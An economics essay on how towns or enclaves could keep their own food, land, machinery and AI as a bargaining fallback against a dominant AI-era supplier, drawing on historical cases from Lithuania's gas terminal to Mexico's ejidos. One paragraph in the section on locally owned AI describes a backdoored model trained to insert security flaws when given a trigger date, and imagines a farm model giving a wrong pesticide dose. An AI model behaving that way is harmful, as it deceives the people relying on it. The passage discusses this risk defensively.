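In 2014 Lithuania bought all its gas from Gazprom, the Russian state company, and paid 15 per cent more than the European average, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Gas Terminal Plans Helped Lithuania Negotiate Lower Price From Gazprom*. To strengthen its bargaining position, it had leased a ship, the Independence, as a floating terminal that could take in liquefied natural gas (LNG) from other countries. In May, months before the ship began work, the gas company Lietuvos Dujos announced a "significant reduction" in Gazprom's price, according to Interfax's *Lietuvos Dujos, Gazprom agree gas price cut* (2014). The company did not publish the figure, but Jegelevicius's *Lithuanian Gas* cites unofficial sources who said the price would fall by 24 per cent, from $488 to $370 per 1,000 cubic metres. Lithuania used roughly 2.5 billion cubic metres a year,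 so a cut of that size was worth nearly $300 million annually, several times what the ship cost to hire.

The energy minister called the lower price a "natural outcome" of building the terminal, according to The New York Times' *Lithuania Offers Example of How to Break Russia's Grip on Energy* (2014). The terminal seems to have worked as a threat even though its gas was more expensive. Reuters' *Lithuania to pay more for Norwegian LNG than Russian gas* gives an LNG price of $397 for 2015, at least 10 per cent above the Russian price. Gazprom therefore charged less than it needed to match the LNG price, which fits Nash's rule better than the outside option principle. One price is weak evidence, though, and in May nobody knew exactly what the LNG would cost.

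The terminal was one of several tools Lithuania was using to put pressure on Gazprom, according to OSW (2014), a Warsaw research centre. The government was also breaking up Lietuvos Dujos, in which Gazprom owned shares, and was demanding compensation before arbitrators in Stockholm for what it called illegal price rises since 2004. Natural Gas World's *Standing Up to Gazprom* raises the possibility that Gazprom cut the price in return for a promise to drop that case. The supply contract was also close to expiry, so the two sides had to negotiate anyway. Weeks later Gazprom demanded $485 from Ukraine, an increase of 81 per cent, which suggests that politics strongly influenced its prices. Nobody can say how much of the 24 per cent cut was due to the terminal.

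Having two sources may also have helped Lithuania bargain with its new supplier, the Norwegian company Statoil. Statoil later cut its LNG price by more than a third, according to MarineLink's *Statoil's LNG Price for Lithuania to Fall by a Third*, though world energy prices had also fallen. But Lithuania produced no gas of its own and had only gained access to another seller. Such access would help people in an AI economy only if some seller remained independent of the first.

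Brazil's disputes over HIV medicines come closer to a test of own production. Brazil gives the drugs to patients free, and it has often threatened companies with a compulsory licence, a government permit to make or import a patented drug without the patent owner's consent. In 2003, drugs from Merck, Roche and Abbott made up 63 per cent of the programme's costs. The Advocate (2003) reported that officials told the companies to cut their prices or let the state laboratory Far-Manguinhos make the drugs, and that Brazil wanted a 40 per cent discount and got 6.7 per cent.

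The threat achieved more in 2005. According to The Advocate (2005), Abbott charged $1.17 a pill for Kaletra, and the health minister said the state laboratory could make it for 68 cents. FDAnews' *Brazil Compulsory Licensing Deadline Expires Today* reported that Abbott first offered only to freeze its price for five years. But Abbott settled that autumn for about 63 cents, close to what the outside option principle predicts.

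In 2007 Brazil carried out its threat and issued a compulsory licence for efavirenz, Merck's AIDS drug. Merck charged $1.59 a tablet and had offered a 30 per cent discount, but Brazil could buy the drug elsewhere for 45 cents, according to IP-Watch's *Brazil Takes Steps To Import Cheaper AIDS Drug Under Trade Law* (2007). Brazil imported generic copies and later made its own. ITPC (2025), a coalition of HIV treatment campaigners, puts the resulting price cut at 58 per cent and the savings at $104 million.

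Under the simple theory, Merck should have matched the 45-cent price if it could make the tablets for less. It may have refused because other countries would have asked for the same price. MSF's *AIDS drugs* notes that Thailand had just taken similar action over efavirenz. An AI supplier with customers in many places would have the same reason to accept losing one of them rather than match a lower price.

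Brazil's laboratories were only part of its outside option. It could also buy efavirenz abroad, and it had the legal power to override the patent. UNU-MERIT, a research institute in Maastricht, points out that producing a drug's active ingredient is harder than turning it into pills, so a country that can only make the pills still needs a foreign source for the ingredient. Brazil's laboratories had some relevant experience because they already made unpatented HIV drugs (Lago and Costa, 2009). Later the government also bargained for know-how. An agreement on another HIV drug, atazanavir, included a patent licence and the transfer of technology to Brazil (Chaves, 2015).

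Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US federal agency, in 1933. President Franklin Roosevelt expected it to charge less than private power companies and so provide a "yardstick" for what electricity ought to cost, according to Financial History (2022). He hoped this would bring down private prices. Electricity use doubled by 1936 in most of the areas TVA served. Neighbouring companies such as Alabama Power lowered their own rates and their customers used more electricity too (Financial History, 2022), so people who bought nothing from TVA seem to have gained from it.

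It is hard to tell how much they gained, because electricity was getting cheaper everywhere. Between 1933 and 1950 average rates fell by 75 per cent for TVA's consumers and by 47 per cent nationally. Private companies also complained that the comparison was unfair because public plants escaped taxes and interest and set nothing aside for wear. Time's *T. V. A. Rates* describes TVA's attempt to answer this complaint. By 2014 TVA charged more than all but one of the larger private utilities in the neighbouring states, according to Glozer (2014), in *Time for the Sun to Set on the Tennessee Valley Authority*, a critical report for the conservative Heritage Foundation.

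TVA used much the same technology as its private rivals, so its costs were at least a rough guide to theirs. Regulators could learn from a farm run by people that food can be grown for 30, but not that the AI supplier grows it for 2. To find that out, a government would have to run a farm with similar AI machinery.

### Subsistence farming and wages

People with land can also bargain over wages, but scholars disagree about whether the land helps them. Lewis (1954), in *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour*, argues that it does. In a country of peasant farmers, men will not leave the family farm for a job that pays less than they would eat at home, so wages cannot fall below that level. Employers usually have to pay at least 30 per cent more, partly because towns are expensive and partly because people dislike giving up an easier-going life.

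The floor disappears if farmers rent their land, because landlords in a crowded country can raise the rent until tenants have barely enough to live on. Lewis also saw that the floor gives employers a motive to keep peasants poor. Plantation owners gained nothing when their neighbours got better seed. He wrote that every imperial power in Africa had impoverished subsistence farming by taking land, demanding forced labour or imposing taxes that drove people into paid work. A company that sells food has a similar motive. If it could raise the buyer's cost of growing her own food from 30 to 40, for instance by buying up the best local land, it could charge her 10 more.

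In *Capitalism and Cheap Labour Power in South Africa* (1972), the sociologist Harold Wolpe argues that farming could push wages down. He examines the reserves, the areas where the law allowed Africans to hold land. Mining companies hired men from the reserves for about a year at a time and then sent them home. Meanwhile, their families grew some of their own food and looked after the children, the sick and the old, so the mines could pay a wage that supported only the worker himself. The Chamber of Mines, which represented the companies, told a wage commission in the 1940s that its cheap labour depended on the men going home. If they stayed in town, their "subsidiary means of subsistence would disappear".

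Wolpe argues that this system needed fields that produced enough to help feed the families, but not so much that the men stayed at home. The Natives Land Act of 1913 stopped Africans from buying land outside the reserves and whites from buying land inside them. The ban on white buyers resembles the human "reservation" that Korinek and Stiglitz suggest, and in Wolpe's view it helped employers by preventing the families from becoming landless. The ban did not preserve the system for long, because population grew, the soil eroded and the state invested little. By 1948 nearly a third of families in the Ciskei reserve had no arable land. Wolpe sees apartheid as an attempt to keep labour cheap by coercion once the reserves could no longer do so.

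Either effect is possible, depending largely on the size of the plot. Suppose a family needs the equivalent of 1,000 kilograms of grain a year, and all the local employers act together. If the family has no land, the employers must pay 1,000, or in time they will run out of healthy workers. If the family's plot yields 600, they can cut the wage to 400. The family lives on 1,000 either way, and the employers get the whole benefit of the plot, just as the food supplier did when the buyer could grow only 60 per cent of what she needed. If the plot yields 1,200, the family can eat without anyone taking a job, so employers must offer something extra to attract a worker.

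Taxes and competition also matter. A tax worth 300 kilograms would leave the family with the larger plot 100 short, so somebody would have to go out to work. Employers competing for workers would bid wages up towards what the work was worth to them, whatever the workers grew at home. South African mines competed little for workers because they recruited through the Chamber's organisations. Wolpe's comparison also assumes that landless families would have earned enough to live on. If jobs were so scarce that they had to accept wages worth 500 kilograms, even the smaller plot would leave its owners better off.

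If AI did all the work, there would be no wages for a plot to raise or lower, and being able to refuse an employer would matter little. The mine owners' reason for keeping the reserves going would also disappear, because an AI economy would not need the next generation of workers. The harvest is all that would remain of Lewis's floor. A family that needed 1,000 kilograms and grew 1,200 could still feed itself, while one that grew 600 would depend on dividends, public payments or charity for the other 400.

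Wolpe's argument would then apply to those payments. A government that gave landless families enough money to buy 1,000 kilograms could give families whose plots yielded 600 kilograms only enough to buy the other 400. The families with plots would gain nothing from their land in an ordinary year, and would go hungry if the crop failed and the payment did not rise. A basic income that paid every family the same amount, whatever it grew, would let them keep the benefit of their harvest.

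## Whether an enclave could run without outside inputs

A plot that feeds a family this year may feed only half of it in two years if the owner can no longer buy fertiliser, diesel or parts. An enclave that plans to live on its own harvest has to know where each of these comes from and how long it could manage without them.

### What a mechanised farm uses up

Industrial food production, processing and distribution all depend on liquid fuel (Boyd and Wilson, 2025, *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*). Suppose a town of 1,000 people grows its grain on 70 hectares. Its tractors and combine harvester burn roughly 100 litres of diesel a hectare, or 7,000 litres a year. The town could replace that diesel with oil pressed from its own rapeseed. A hectare yields a little over 1,000 litres, so six or seven more hectares would be enough, though most modern engines need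 the oil chemically converted first.

The crop also needs about 7 tonnes of nitrogen a year. Factories make nitrogen fertiliser by combining nitrogen from the air with hydrogen, usually from natural gas, at high temperature and pressure. The hydrogen can also come from splitting water with electricity. Making this much nitrogen fertiliser that way would take very roughly 100,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which a quarter of a hectare of solar panels could provide. The University of Minnesota has run a small wind-powered ammonia plant since 2013, so this can work on a village scale. But the village couldn't make the compressors, catalysts and pressure vessels that the plant needs.

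| Input | How long a stock keeps | What the town could use instead | What it could not make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel | About a year, longer with additives | Rapeseed oil, oxen | Engines, tractor batteries |
| Nitrogen fertiliser | Years, if dry | Beans, clover, manure, human waste | An ammonia plant |
| Seed | A few years | Wheat and beans from its own harvest | Most hybrid maize and vegetable seed |
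| Spare parts | Decades for metal, about ten years for rubber | Simple parts from a workshop | Bearings, tyres, fuel injectors |
| Chips and software | Decades, if dry | Older machines without electronics | Any modern chip |
| Veterinary drugs | One to three years | Fewer animals | Vaccines, most antibiotics |

Farmers also need credit, because they pay for seed and fuel months before they sell the crop. Neighbours can lend one another grain or labour until the harvest. But a foreign maker of tractor parts will want money it can spend elsewhere, so the enclave must sell something abroad or build up savings before it closes its borders.

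If the firm that sells food also sells these inputs, it can raise the town's cost of feeding itself without buying any of its land. Suppose the town spends $4 a day per person to grow its food, and $1 of that pays for fertiliser, fuel and parts from the firm. If the firm quadruples the price of those inputs, home-grown food costs $7, and the firm can charge up to $7 for its own food. It could keep raising the price of the inputs until the town would do better farming without them. A few years' stock of inputs, or another maker, would limit the damage.

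A solar-powered well is much easier to keep running. The panels last 25 years or more, but the pump and its electronic controller often fail within about ten. A village with two spare sets could probably run its well for a generation. A hand pump can lift water about 45 metres without electricity and needs little more than new seals and rods. Even so, surveys in sub-Saharan Africa have found around a quarter of hand pumps out of order, often because nobody had the parts or the money to repair them.

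### Self-reliance that rested on imports

North Korea tried to grow all its own food after the partition of Korea in 1948 cut it off from the more fertile South. Its official ideology was juche, which roughly means "self-reliance". But its farms used Soviet oil both as fuel and as a raw material for fertiliser, openDemocracy notes. The Association for Asian Studies' *North Korea's 1990s Famine in Historical Perspective* reports that the Soviet Union supplied oil at subsidised "friendship" prices, then demanded the market price after 1989.

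*Famine in North Korea*, by Noland, Robinson and Wang, describes how a shortage of one input led to shortages of others. Fertiliser factories ran short of petroleum, and a coal shortage shut another plant. Crop diseases got worse for lack of farm chemicals. Tractors had neither fuel nor parts, so farmers went back to draught animals. Power shortages disrupted electric irrigation pumps, and a lack of vehicle fuel delayed deliveries of harvested grain. In the 1991 break with the former Soviet republics, North Korea lost trade equal to 40 per cent of its total imports. It had already defaulted on its foreign debts, so it could not borrow to buy inputs elsewhere.

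North Korea's harvests peaked around 1989. By 1991 the government was urging people to eat only two meals a day, and deaths from the famine peaked in 1997. Estimates at the time ranged from 900,000 to 3.5 million deaths. Noland and Haggard (2007), in *Famine in North Korea*, later put the toll at up to 1 million, or about 5 per cent of the population. The government blamed the floods of 1995, but food production had already been falling for years.

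The missing inputs were only part of the cause. The government spent perhaps a quarter of national income on its armed forces, and its rationing system determined who went hungry. Trying to grow everything at home had also worn out the soil and stripped hillsides of trees, which made flooding worse. Noland, Robinson and Wang compared remedies using a model of the economy. In it, restoring the flooded fields left the country short of the 3.7 million tonnes of grain that UN agencies considered the minimum for human consumption, while importing food commercially met it. Their data were poor, since nobody outside the country knew its population, harvest or stocks. A cold country with little good land was always going to struggle to feed itself, but an enclave could choose a better site.

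Cuba lost the same patron but had far fewer deaths. The Soviet bloc had bought Cuba's sugar at well above world prices and sold it oil, fertiliser, grain and animal feed. Between 1989 and 1993 Cuba's imports fell by about three quarters. Sugar cane yields dropped by more than a third, and the average diet fell from about 2,900 kilocalories a day to under 1,900. The average adult lost around 5 kilograms, and some 50,000 people developed a nerve disease, often affecting their sight, that doctors linked mainly to poor nutrition.

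Cubans trained oxen to replace tractors, planted gardens on empty city lots and turned most state farms into cooperatives. Vegetable harvests recovered well, but staple crops recovered less, and Cuba still buys most of its food abroad. It probably escaped mass starvation because crops grow there all year, rations reached nearly everyone, and some food imports never stopped. A closed enclave could copy the gardens and the rationing, but it would have no imports.

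Unlike those two countries, Qatar had money. In June 2017 Saudi Arabia and three other Arab states cut off trade with it, and the Saudi lorries that had brought most of its milk stopped coming. A Qatari company, Baladna, flew in thousands of dairy cows and housed them in cooled barns in the desert. Within about a year the country produced enough fresh milk for itself, and it later exported some.

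But the cows eat hay and grain from abroad. At 20 kilograms of dry feed a day each, 20,000 cows need nearly 150,000 tonnes a year. Qatar had replaced imported milk with imported feed, which is easier to store and comes from more sellers. This worked during the boycott because sea and air routes stayed open. All of Qatar's sea trade passes through the Strait of Hormuz, so a closure like the one in 2026 threatens the feed supply.

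The Old Order Amish, of whom there are roughly 400,000, mostly in the United States, depend on outside inputs. They restrict technology to protect their family and church life, and have never tried to live without trade. Their farmers plough with horses, but many use the horses to pull machines that have their own petrol or diesel engines, and they buy fuel, steel, fertiliser and pesticides. Dairy farmers cool their milk with diesel-powered equipment because the companies that buy it require refrigeration. In the largest settlements most men no longer farm. They make furniture, build houses or work in factories, and sell mainly to outsiders. When the Amish fall seriously ill, they go to ordinary hospitals.

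The Amish stay practised at breeding draught horses, making harness and repairing horse-drawn machinery because they use these things every week. Another town would have to pay people to maintain these skills.

### Harvests without industry

The best-known estimates of farming without industrial inputs come from researchers at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) and their collaborators. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) modelled crop yields after a solar storm, cyberattack or other disaster destroys electricity grids worldwide. They related present yields of wheat, maize, rice and soya to fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, allowing for climate and soil, then predicted yields with those inputs reduced or removed.

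If stored diesel kept every tractor running for the first year, but only about a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticide was left and powered irrigation pumps stopped, yields would fall by an estimated 15 per cent for soya and 37 per cent for wheat, with maize and rice in between. From the second year, with no fuel or factory fertiliser and only draught cattle and their manure to replace them, yields would be 35 to 48 per cent below normal. Parts of Central Europe would lose up to 75 per cent, while Africa, where farmers buy fewer inputs, would lose about 26 per cent on average.

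Losses could be larger than this. Moersdorf and her co-authors had no suitable data on improved crop varieties and think that leaving them out probably understates the losses. Their method also compares fields that receive many inputs with fields whose farmers are used to working with few, and a farmer who had just lost her tractor would probably do worse than one who had always worked with oxen.

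In an earlier paper, *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues make the harsher assumption that yields fall by 60 per cent, to roughly their level before the Industrial Revolution. They still find enough food to meet 115 per cent of human needs, provided that people stop feeding edible crops to animals, make no biofuel and halve food waste. Beans and other legumes would supply nitrogen, and ash from wood in landfills would supply potassium.

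North America would have 5,500 kilocalories of food per person a day and Europe 1,300, so 440 million people would have to move between continents, by sailing ship if necessary. Cole and her co-authors consider only technical feasibility, not politics or economics. That is a large omission because the plan involves moving 280 million Europeans.

Lower yields mainly mean that an enclave needs more land. At yields 60 per cent lower, growing one person's grain and the seed for next year takes about 0.19 hectares instead of 0.07, which is about as much cropland as there is per person in the world today. A community that bought just enough land for modern farming could not feed itself if it had to farm without outside inputs.

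Ahvo, Heino and colleagues (2023), in *Agricultural input shocks affect crop yields more in the high-yielding areas*, estimate that halving all inputs would cut the world's maize harvest by up to 26 per cent and its wheat harvest by up to 21 per cent. Fertiliser has the largest effect of any input. Losses vary widely by country, with wheat output falling by 48 per cent in Germany and 1 per cent in Australia. The data are from around 2000, but the pattern suggests that a town able to make half the fertiliser it needs would keep most of its harvest.

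An enclave that closed its borders would also be better prepared than the victims of a sudden global blackout. It could choose when to close, fill its stores, train its oxen and keep its own solar panels running.

### Repairs, locks and freezers

A farmer with the right spare part for a tractor may still be unable to fit it, because the tractor's software has to accept the part first. The best-known dispute over this concerns Deere, the maker of John Deere tractors. According to the FTC, the US competition and consumer regulator, only Deere's software can carry out every electronic repair on its machines, and Deere supplied the full version only to its authorised dealers. The FTC and five states sued Deere in January 2025.

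Deere and the plaintiffs in a repair lawsuit filed a settlement in July 2026. For ten years, Deere must offer farmers and independent mechanics the same repair tools as its dealers, so that they can clear fault codes, pair new electronic parts with a machine and restart one that has shut down over its emissions. Raza (2026), in *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*, reports that Deere had called the lawsuit baseless. The company admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to comply while the judge considered the order. Farmers are still arguing over a separate $99 million settlement for past repairs. Martin (2026), in *Farmer Seeks Delay in John Deere Settlement Deadlines*, reports that a Missouri farmer asked the court to suspend its deadlines because of missing invoices and duplicate records.

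The FTC settlement helps farmers who trade with Deere much more than it would help an enclave. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2026) lets Deere provide the repair tools by subscription and keep all rights to the software. Some repairs to one outside supplier's engines also require that supplier's approval first. An enclave whose subscription lapsed would lose the tools, and a court order would be little help if courts could no longer control the supplier.

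Sellers can also disable machines remotely. In 2022 Russian soldiers took Deere equipment from a dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, and moved some of it to Chechnya, where they found that the dealer had locked it. A seller could use the same lock against an owner who had paid.

Food distribution is also exposed to cyberattacks. In June 2025 an attack on United Natural Foods, the main distributor for the American grocery chain Whole Foods, left gaps on shelves across the country. In October 2026 attackers took control of refrigeration in hundreds of French shops. On 2 November similar attacks hit several other countries, and a supermarket in Sjöbo, Sweden, found its fridges and freezers set to 50 degrees Celsius, according to ABC News' *Freezers at supermarkets in several European countries hit by apparent cyberattacks* (2026). *European countries hit by supermarket freezer cyberattacks*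 (Cole, 2026) reports that the attacks ruined food worth millions of euros and that 13 Irish shops threw out chilled and frozen stock.

Nobody went hungry because of the cyberattacks. The Belgian chain Delhaize said its distribution centres and deliveries were running normally, and an Estonian firm stopped one attack within minutes. But a single weakness affected shops in many places at once. *Sweden's Freezer Hack* (Teige, 2026) reports that, according to the head of Sweden's cyber security centre, the attacks mainly affected older systems from one manufacturer. An enclave could keep its pumps and cold stores off the internet, and dry grain needs no freezer, but it would then have to do without remote diagnosis and updates. If every farm bought the same tractor, one fault could still stop them all.

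### Machines and AI that the enclave owns

An enclave could use modern machinery without relying on a subscription by buying robots, tractors and computers outright and running AI on its own hardware. Developers publish many capable models that anyone can download, and in late 2026 the best of these were only months behind the best closed ones. A downloaded model works without a connection, and nobody outside can withdraw it or raise its price. Residents could also switch it off, unlike the guardian AI in kh's proposal for a world without AGI.

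Having a model that is months behind would hardly matter for growing wheat. A model that can diagnose leaf rust or explain how to rebuild a pump will still be able to do so in thirty years. The lag matters more for security, because an attacker with a newer model may find flaws in the enclave's equipment that the old one misses.

The computers are harder to replace than the model. A server with eight data-centre chips draws up to about 10 kilowatts. Powering it takes some 2,000 square metres of solar panels, which a town could afford. But the chips will eventually fail, and making new ones takes machines and materials from specialised firms around the world. Even the United States and China rely on foreign suppliers for parts of that work. The enclave could store spares for decades, or fall back on smaller models that run on an ordinary laptop.

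Residents would also have to trust a model they did not train. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Further safety training failed to remove this behavior. A farm model with a similar hidden fault could give good advice for years and then recommend the wrong dose of a pesticide. Cutting the internet connection would not help, because a date is enough to trigger the change. Comparing answers from different developers' models would catch some errors, as would a farmer who knew the right dose.

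### How many people it takes

A village of 1,000 could farm by hand and with animals, but most of its people would have to take part. At preindustrial yields, it would farm about 190 hectares. Moersdorf and her co-authors assume one draught animal for every 5 hectares, or 38 in all. Someone skilled with a scythe cuts perhaps 0.4 hectares a day, while two or three others gather and bind the crop. To finish the harvest in two weeks, the village would need 34 mowers and up to 100 helpers. It would also need a smith, a miller and a midwife. A craft that only two or three people know can die with them, as may have happened in Tasmania. Historical villages of this size usually bought their iron and salt.

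With modern machinery and fertiliser, one person on a combine harvester could bring in the grain from 70 hectares in three or four days. A dozen people, including a mechanic, an electrician and someone who understands soils and crop diseases, might run the whole farm. If the tractor work takes 400 hours a year and a tractor lasts 10,000 hours, one tractor could serve for 25 years. Three tractors and a large store of parts might last a lifetime, though tyres, hoses and seals would perish sooner.

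Building new tractors takes steelworks, foundries, and makers of rubber, bearings and engines. A large industrial country can support all of these, but a town cannot, and most small countries import their tractors. No country has made modern chips entirely by itself.

AI could reduce the number of experts an enclave needs, since one model can hold the textbook knowledge of a vet, an agronomist and an engineer, but it does not replace a steelworks. Very capable AI might one day design a compact factory that makes most of its own parts, though the enclave would have to obtain that factory before its suppliers stopped selling.

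Textbook knowledge is also not enough. Cole, Denkenberger and their co-authors warn that most people who would have to farm by hand have never done it and are not used to physical work. A town that wanted oxen as a last resort would need a few families to plough with them every year, even when a tractor could do the job in an afternoon.

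## Who should hold the reserve, and whether they would keep it

The families who plough with oxen every year need somebody to own the fields and pay for the practice, and that owner will also receive offers for the land. If an AI firm bid $40,500 for a plot whose crop sells for $810 a year, as in the earlier example, the reserve would last only as long as the people entitled to sell it refused. Who can sell depends on whether a household, a cooperative, a trust or a state owns the land.

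| Holder | Who decides | Who can sell | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | The owner | The owner, her heirs, or a lender who forecloses | Debt, tax, a good offer, division among heirs |
| Cooperative | A board that the members elect | The members, often by a special majority | Few members vote, or most vote to sell and share the money |
| Trust | Trustees, following a founding document | The trustees, if the document allows it | Debt, or trustees who neglect the land |
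| State | Ministers and officials | The government, sometimes only after a referendum | Budget cuts, favouritism, a change of policy |

A state can pay for upkeep out of taxes and never has to sell land to buy food, but its politicians often want the cash that a sale would bring. English county councils have owned farms since the 1890s and rent them to people who cannot afford to buy one. Their holdings fell from roughly 425,000 acres in 1977 to about half that in 2017, largely because councils sold land to balance their budgets.

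New York State made its Forest Preserve, now about 3 million acres in the Adirondack and Catskill mountains, much harder to sell. Since 1895 the state constitution has forbidden leasing, selling or exchanging the land unless two successive legislatures and then the voters approve an exception. Voters have approved about twenty exceptions, mostly for small areas, but nobody has yet tested the ban by offering 25 times what the forest is worth.

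### Native American land after 1887

The United States once banned sales of Native American land and then lifted the ban piece by piece. The General Allotment Act of 1887, or Dawes Act, let the president divide a tribe's reservation into plots for individuals, usually 40 to 160 acres (16 to 65 hectares). According to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*, the government kept legal title in trust for 25 years, during which the holder could not sell or lease the plot without its approval. Supporters wanted to turn Native Americans into farmers, and many also wanted land for settlers and railroads. Native holdings fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934.

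The ban did not protect about 60 million of those acres. Once a tribe's members had their plots, officials treated the rest of the reservation as surplus, and the tribe ceded or sold it to the government for use by settlers and companies. The surplus often included the most productive land.

Individual tribal members lost another 27 million acres within 47 years, about two thirds of the nearly 41 million acres that UCLA Anderson Review says they were allotted. Some owners sold when their 25 years ran out, because the government had given them no equipment or training and they had nothing else to sell. From 1902 heirs could sell inherited plots early, and a single heir whom officials considered competent could demand the sale of the whole plot.

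From 1906 the secretary of the interior could declare an owner competent and end the trust without her consent or knowledge. The plot then became taxable, and some owners lost land at tax auctions while they believed the government still held it in trust. Once the trust ended, an owner could also mortgage her land and lose it to the lender. FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)* adds that swindlers took property from others. Even owners who kept their plots often leased them to outsiders for less than full payment, according to the Native Land Information System's *The General Allotment Act of 1887 Crippled Native Agriculture for Generations*.

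In most of these cases, the land changed hands after the ban had expired or after Congress or an official had lifted it. Allotment is therefore weak evidence against bans on sale in general, but much better evidence against bans that expire or that officials can lift for one owner at a time.

The Indian Reorganization Act of 1934 stopped allotment and extended the remaining trusts indefinitely. Land could still leave the trust if a non-Indian inherited it or if the owner persuaded the secretary of the interior to release it, but the large losses ended. The government now holds about 56 million acres in trust for tribes and individuals. But Congress could also withdraw this protection, and in the 1950s it ended federal recognition of more than 100 tribes, which together lost over a million acres.

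### Water for the reserved land

A farm in a dry region also needs water that upstream neighbours cannot use up. The Gros Ventre and Assiniboine people of Fort Belknap, Montana, gave up most of a larger territory in an agreement that Congress ratified in 1888. The agreement had no terms on water. Settlers on the ceded land then dammed the Milk River and diverted at least 120 cubic feet (3.4 cubic metres) a second. They had followed Montana law, which gives the better right to whoever uses the water first, and they argued that their farms would be worthless without the water.

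The Supreme Court ruled for the reservation in *Winters v. United States* (1908). It reasoned that the reserved land was "practically valueless" without irrigation, so the tribes could hardly have meant to keep the land and give up the river. It also said that courts should read ambiguous agreements with Indians in the Indians' favour. Finally, it rejected the settlers' argument that Montana's admission as a state in 1889 had cancelled any claim the reservation had to the water.

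Later courts held that such a water right dates from the reservation's creation and survives even if nobody uses the water. This is unusual in the American West, where a farmer who stops using water can lose the right to it. That protection suits an emergency reserve, because some of its fields and wells may stand idle for years.

But people can hold a legal right to water without receiving any. The Fort Belknap tribes and Montana agreed on how much water the tribes could claim only in 2001, 93 years after the judgment. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Navajo Nation's treaty did not oblige the federal government to take active steps to secure water for it. The Milk River settlers had already spent thousands of dollars on dams and ditches when they lost the case. A government that meant to reserve water for people would cause far less conflict if it did so before data centres and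 factories came to rely on the same river.

### What the protection cost

Farms on trust land have usually produced less than farms whose owners may sell them. In *Land Tenure and Agricultural Productivity on Indian Reservations*, Anderson and Lueck (1992) found that the value of farm output per acre on large reservations was 30 to 40 per cent lower on individual trust land than on land in full private ownership, and 80 to 90 per cent lower on land that tribes held collectively. If grain yields fell by 35 per cent, growing one person's 270 kilograms would take about 0.11 hectares instead of 0.07, still well within the world average of 0.19 hectares of cropland a person. A fall of 85 per cent would raise the requirement to 0.47 hectares, more than twice that average.

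One cause is that banks seldom lend against land they cannot seize, so owners struggle to pay for wells and machinery. Another is the division of plots among heirs, which the 1934 law did not stop. Suppose the owner of the grain plot has three children, each of them has three, and so on. After four generations the plot has 81 owners. If an AI firm rents it for $1,620 a year, each owner gets $20. If the owners farm it themselves, each gets 3.3 kilograms of grain. Most would have little reason to take part in decisions about the plot. Between 2013 and 2022 the federal government spent about $1.7 billion buying small shares like these from willing owners and passing them to tribes.

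The ban on sale does not explain the whole difference in output. *Land Tenure and Other Institutional Barriers Limit Native American Agriculture*, published in Choices, reports that officials allotted reservations faster where they had more prime farmland, and that much of this land later left Native ownership. The land that remained in trust may therefore have been worse. However, Ge notes that better land, which goes with higher incomes elsewhere in the United States, does not always do so on reservations. Leonard, Parker and Anderson argue in *Poverty from Incomplete Property Rights* that efforts to prevent further transfers helped cause reservation poverty.

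In *Property Rights without Transfer Rights*, Dippel, Frye and Leonard account for land quality by comparing trust land with freely saleable land on the same reservation. They follow individual plots through five sets of satellite data to control for permanent differences such as soil. The gap between the two kinds of land widened between 1974 and 2012. But they focus particularly on development, meaning the spread of buildings for industry, tourism and services. A food reserve is meant to prevent that kind of change, so part of what they count as a loss would be a success for the reserve.

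Long leases can remove much of the cost. In the 19th century the government divided land around Palm Springs, California, into a checkerboard of square miles, alternating between a railroad and the Agua Caliente band. The railroad's squares could be bought and mortgaged freely, while the band's stayed in trust. Akee (2009) found that the trust land did about as well as the rest under certain conditions, mainly a 1959 change in the law that allowed leases of up to 99 years. Builders then put up houses on the trust squares too. The owners kept their title and earned rent, but they could not have grown food there in an emergency, so a reserve would have to limit leases to farming.

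### Mexico's unsaleable farms

Mexico combined a ban on sale with a duty to farm. Between 1914 and 1992 it broke up large estates and gave the land to peasant communities called ejidos, whose members each received a plot. According to *Delinking Land Rights from Land Use* (de Janvry, Emerick and colleagues, 2015), members could not sell or rent their plots or hire labour. A family that left its plot uncultivated for two years running lost it to the next person on a waiting list.

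A rule like this would keep up the skills of a reserve's farmers. But in Mexico it also kept many families in poorly paid work, and a black market in plots developed in parts of the country. Some political scientists think the ruling party valued the arrangement because farmers who could lose their land had reason to support it. Officials who inspected the fields of a human-held reserve could gain the same power over its farmers.

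Mexico changed its constitution in 1992 and over the next 14 years gave land certificates to more than 3.6 million families, who could then rent out their plots, sell them to other members of their ejido (farming community) or leave them idle. De Janvry and colleagues compared ejidos that received certificates early with those that received them later. Families with certificates became 28 per cent more likely to have a member who had migrated, and the communities' population fell by about 4 per cent. The area under crops hardly changed, because the remaining farmers took over the land of those who left, and the average farm grew by 5 to 10 per cent. Families also spent more on goods other than food, which suggests that the change made them better off.

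The fields survived the reform better than the workforce did. That would suit a reserve farmed by machine, but not one that might have to harvest by hand.

An ejido's members had to vote for full private title before they could sell land to outsiders. Most ejidos never took that step, and ejidos and indigenous communities together still hold about half of Mexico's land. Developers bought a good deal of ejido land near cities and beaches, where they could pay far more than farmers. Letting each community decide whether to allow sales to outsiders kept most land under local ownership, but it was least effective where the offers were highest.

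### Customers who own their supplier

People who cannot each keep a farm or power station could own one together. In *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), the law professor Henry Hansmann explains when this makes sense. People who only buy from a firm risk paying too much or getting bad service, while its owners have to watch its managers, risk their money and settle disagreements with one another. Hansmann argues that the most efficient arrangement minimizes the total of these costs for everybody who deals with the firm. Customers are good candidates to own a firm if it would otherwise exploit them as a monopoly and they want much the same thing from it.

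Suppose a household uses 12,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, which cost 10 cents each to supply. A monopolist charges 15 cents, so the household overpays by $600 a year. If owning the company jointly costs each household $100 a year in meetings, mistakes and careless management, the customers gain by taking it over. If a competitor pushes the price down to 10.5 cents, the household overpays by only $60, and joint ownership would cost more than it saves.

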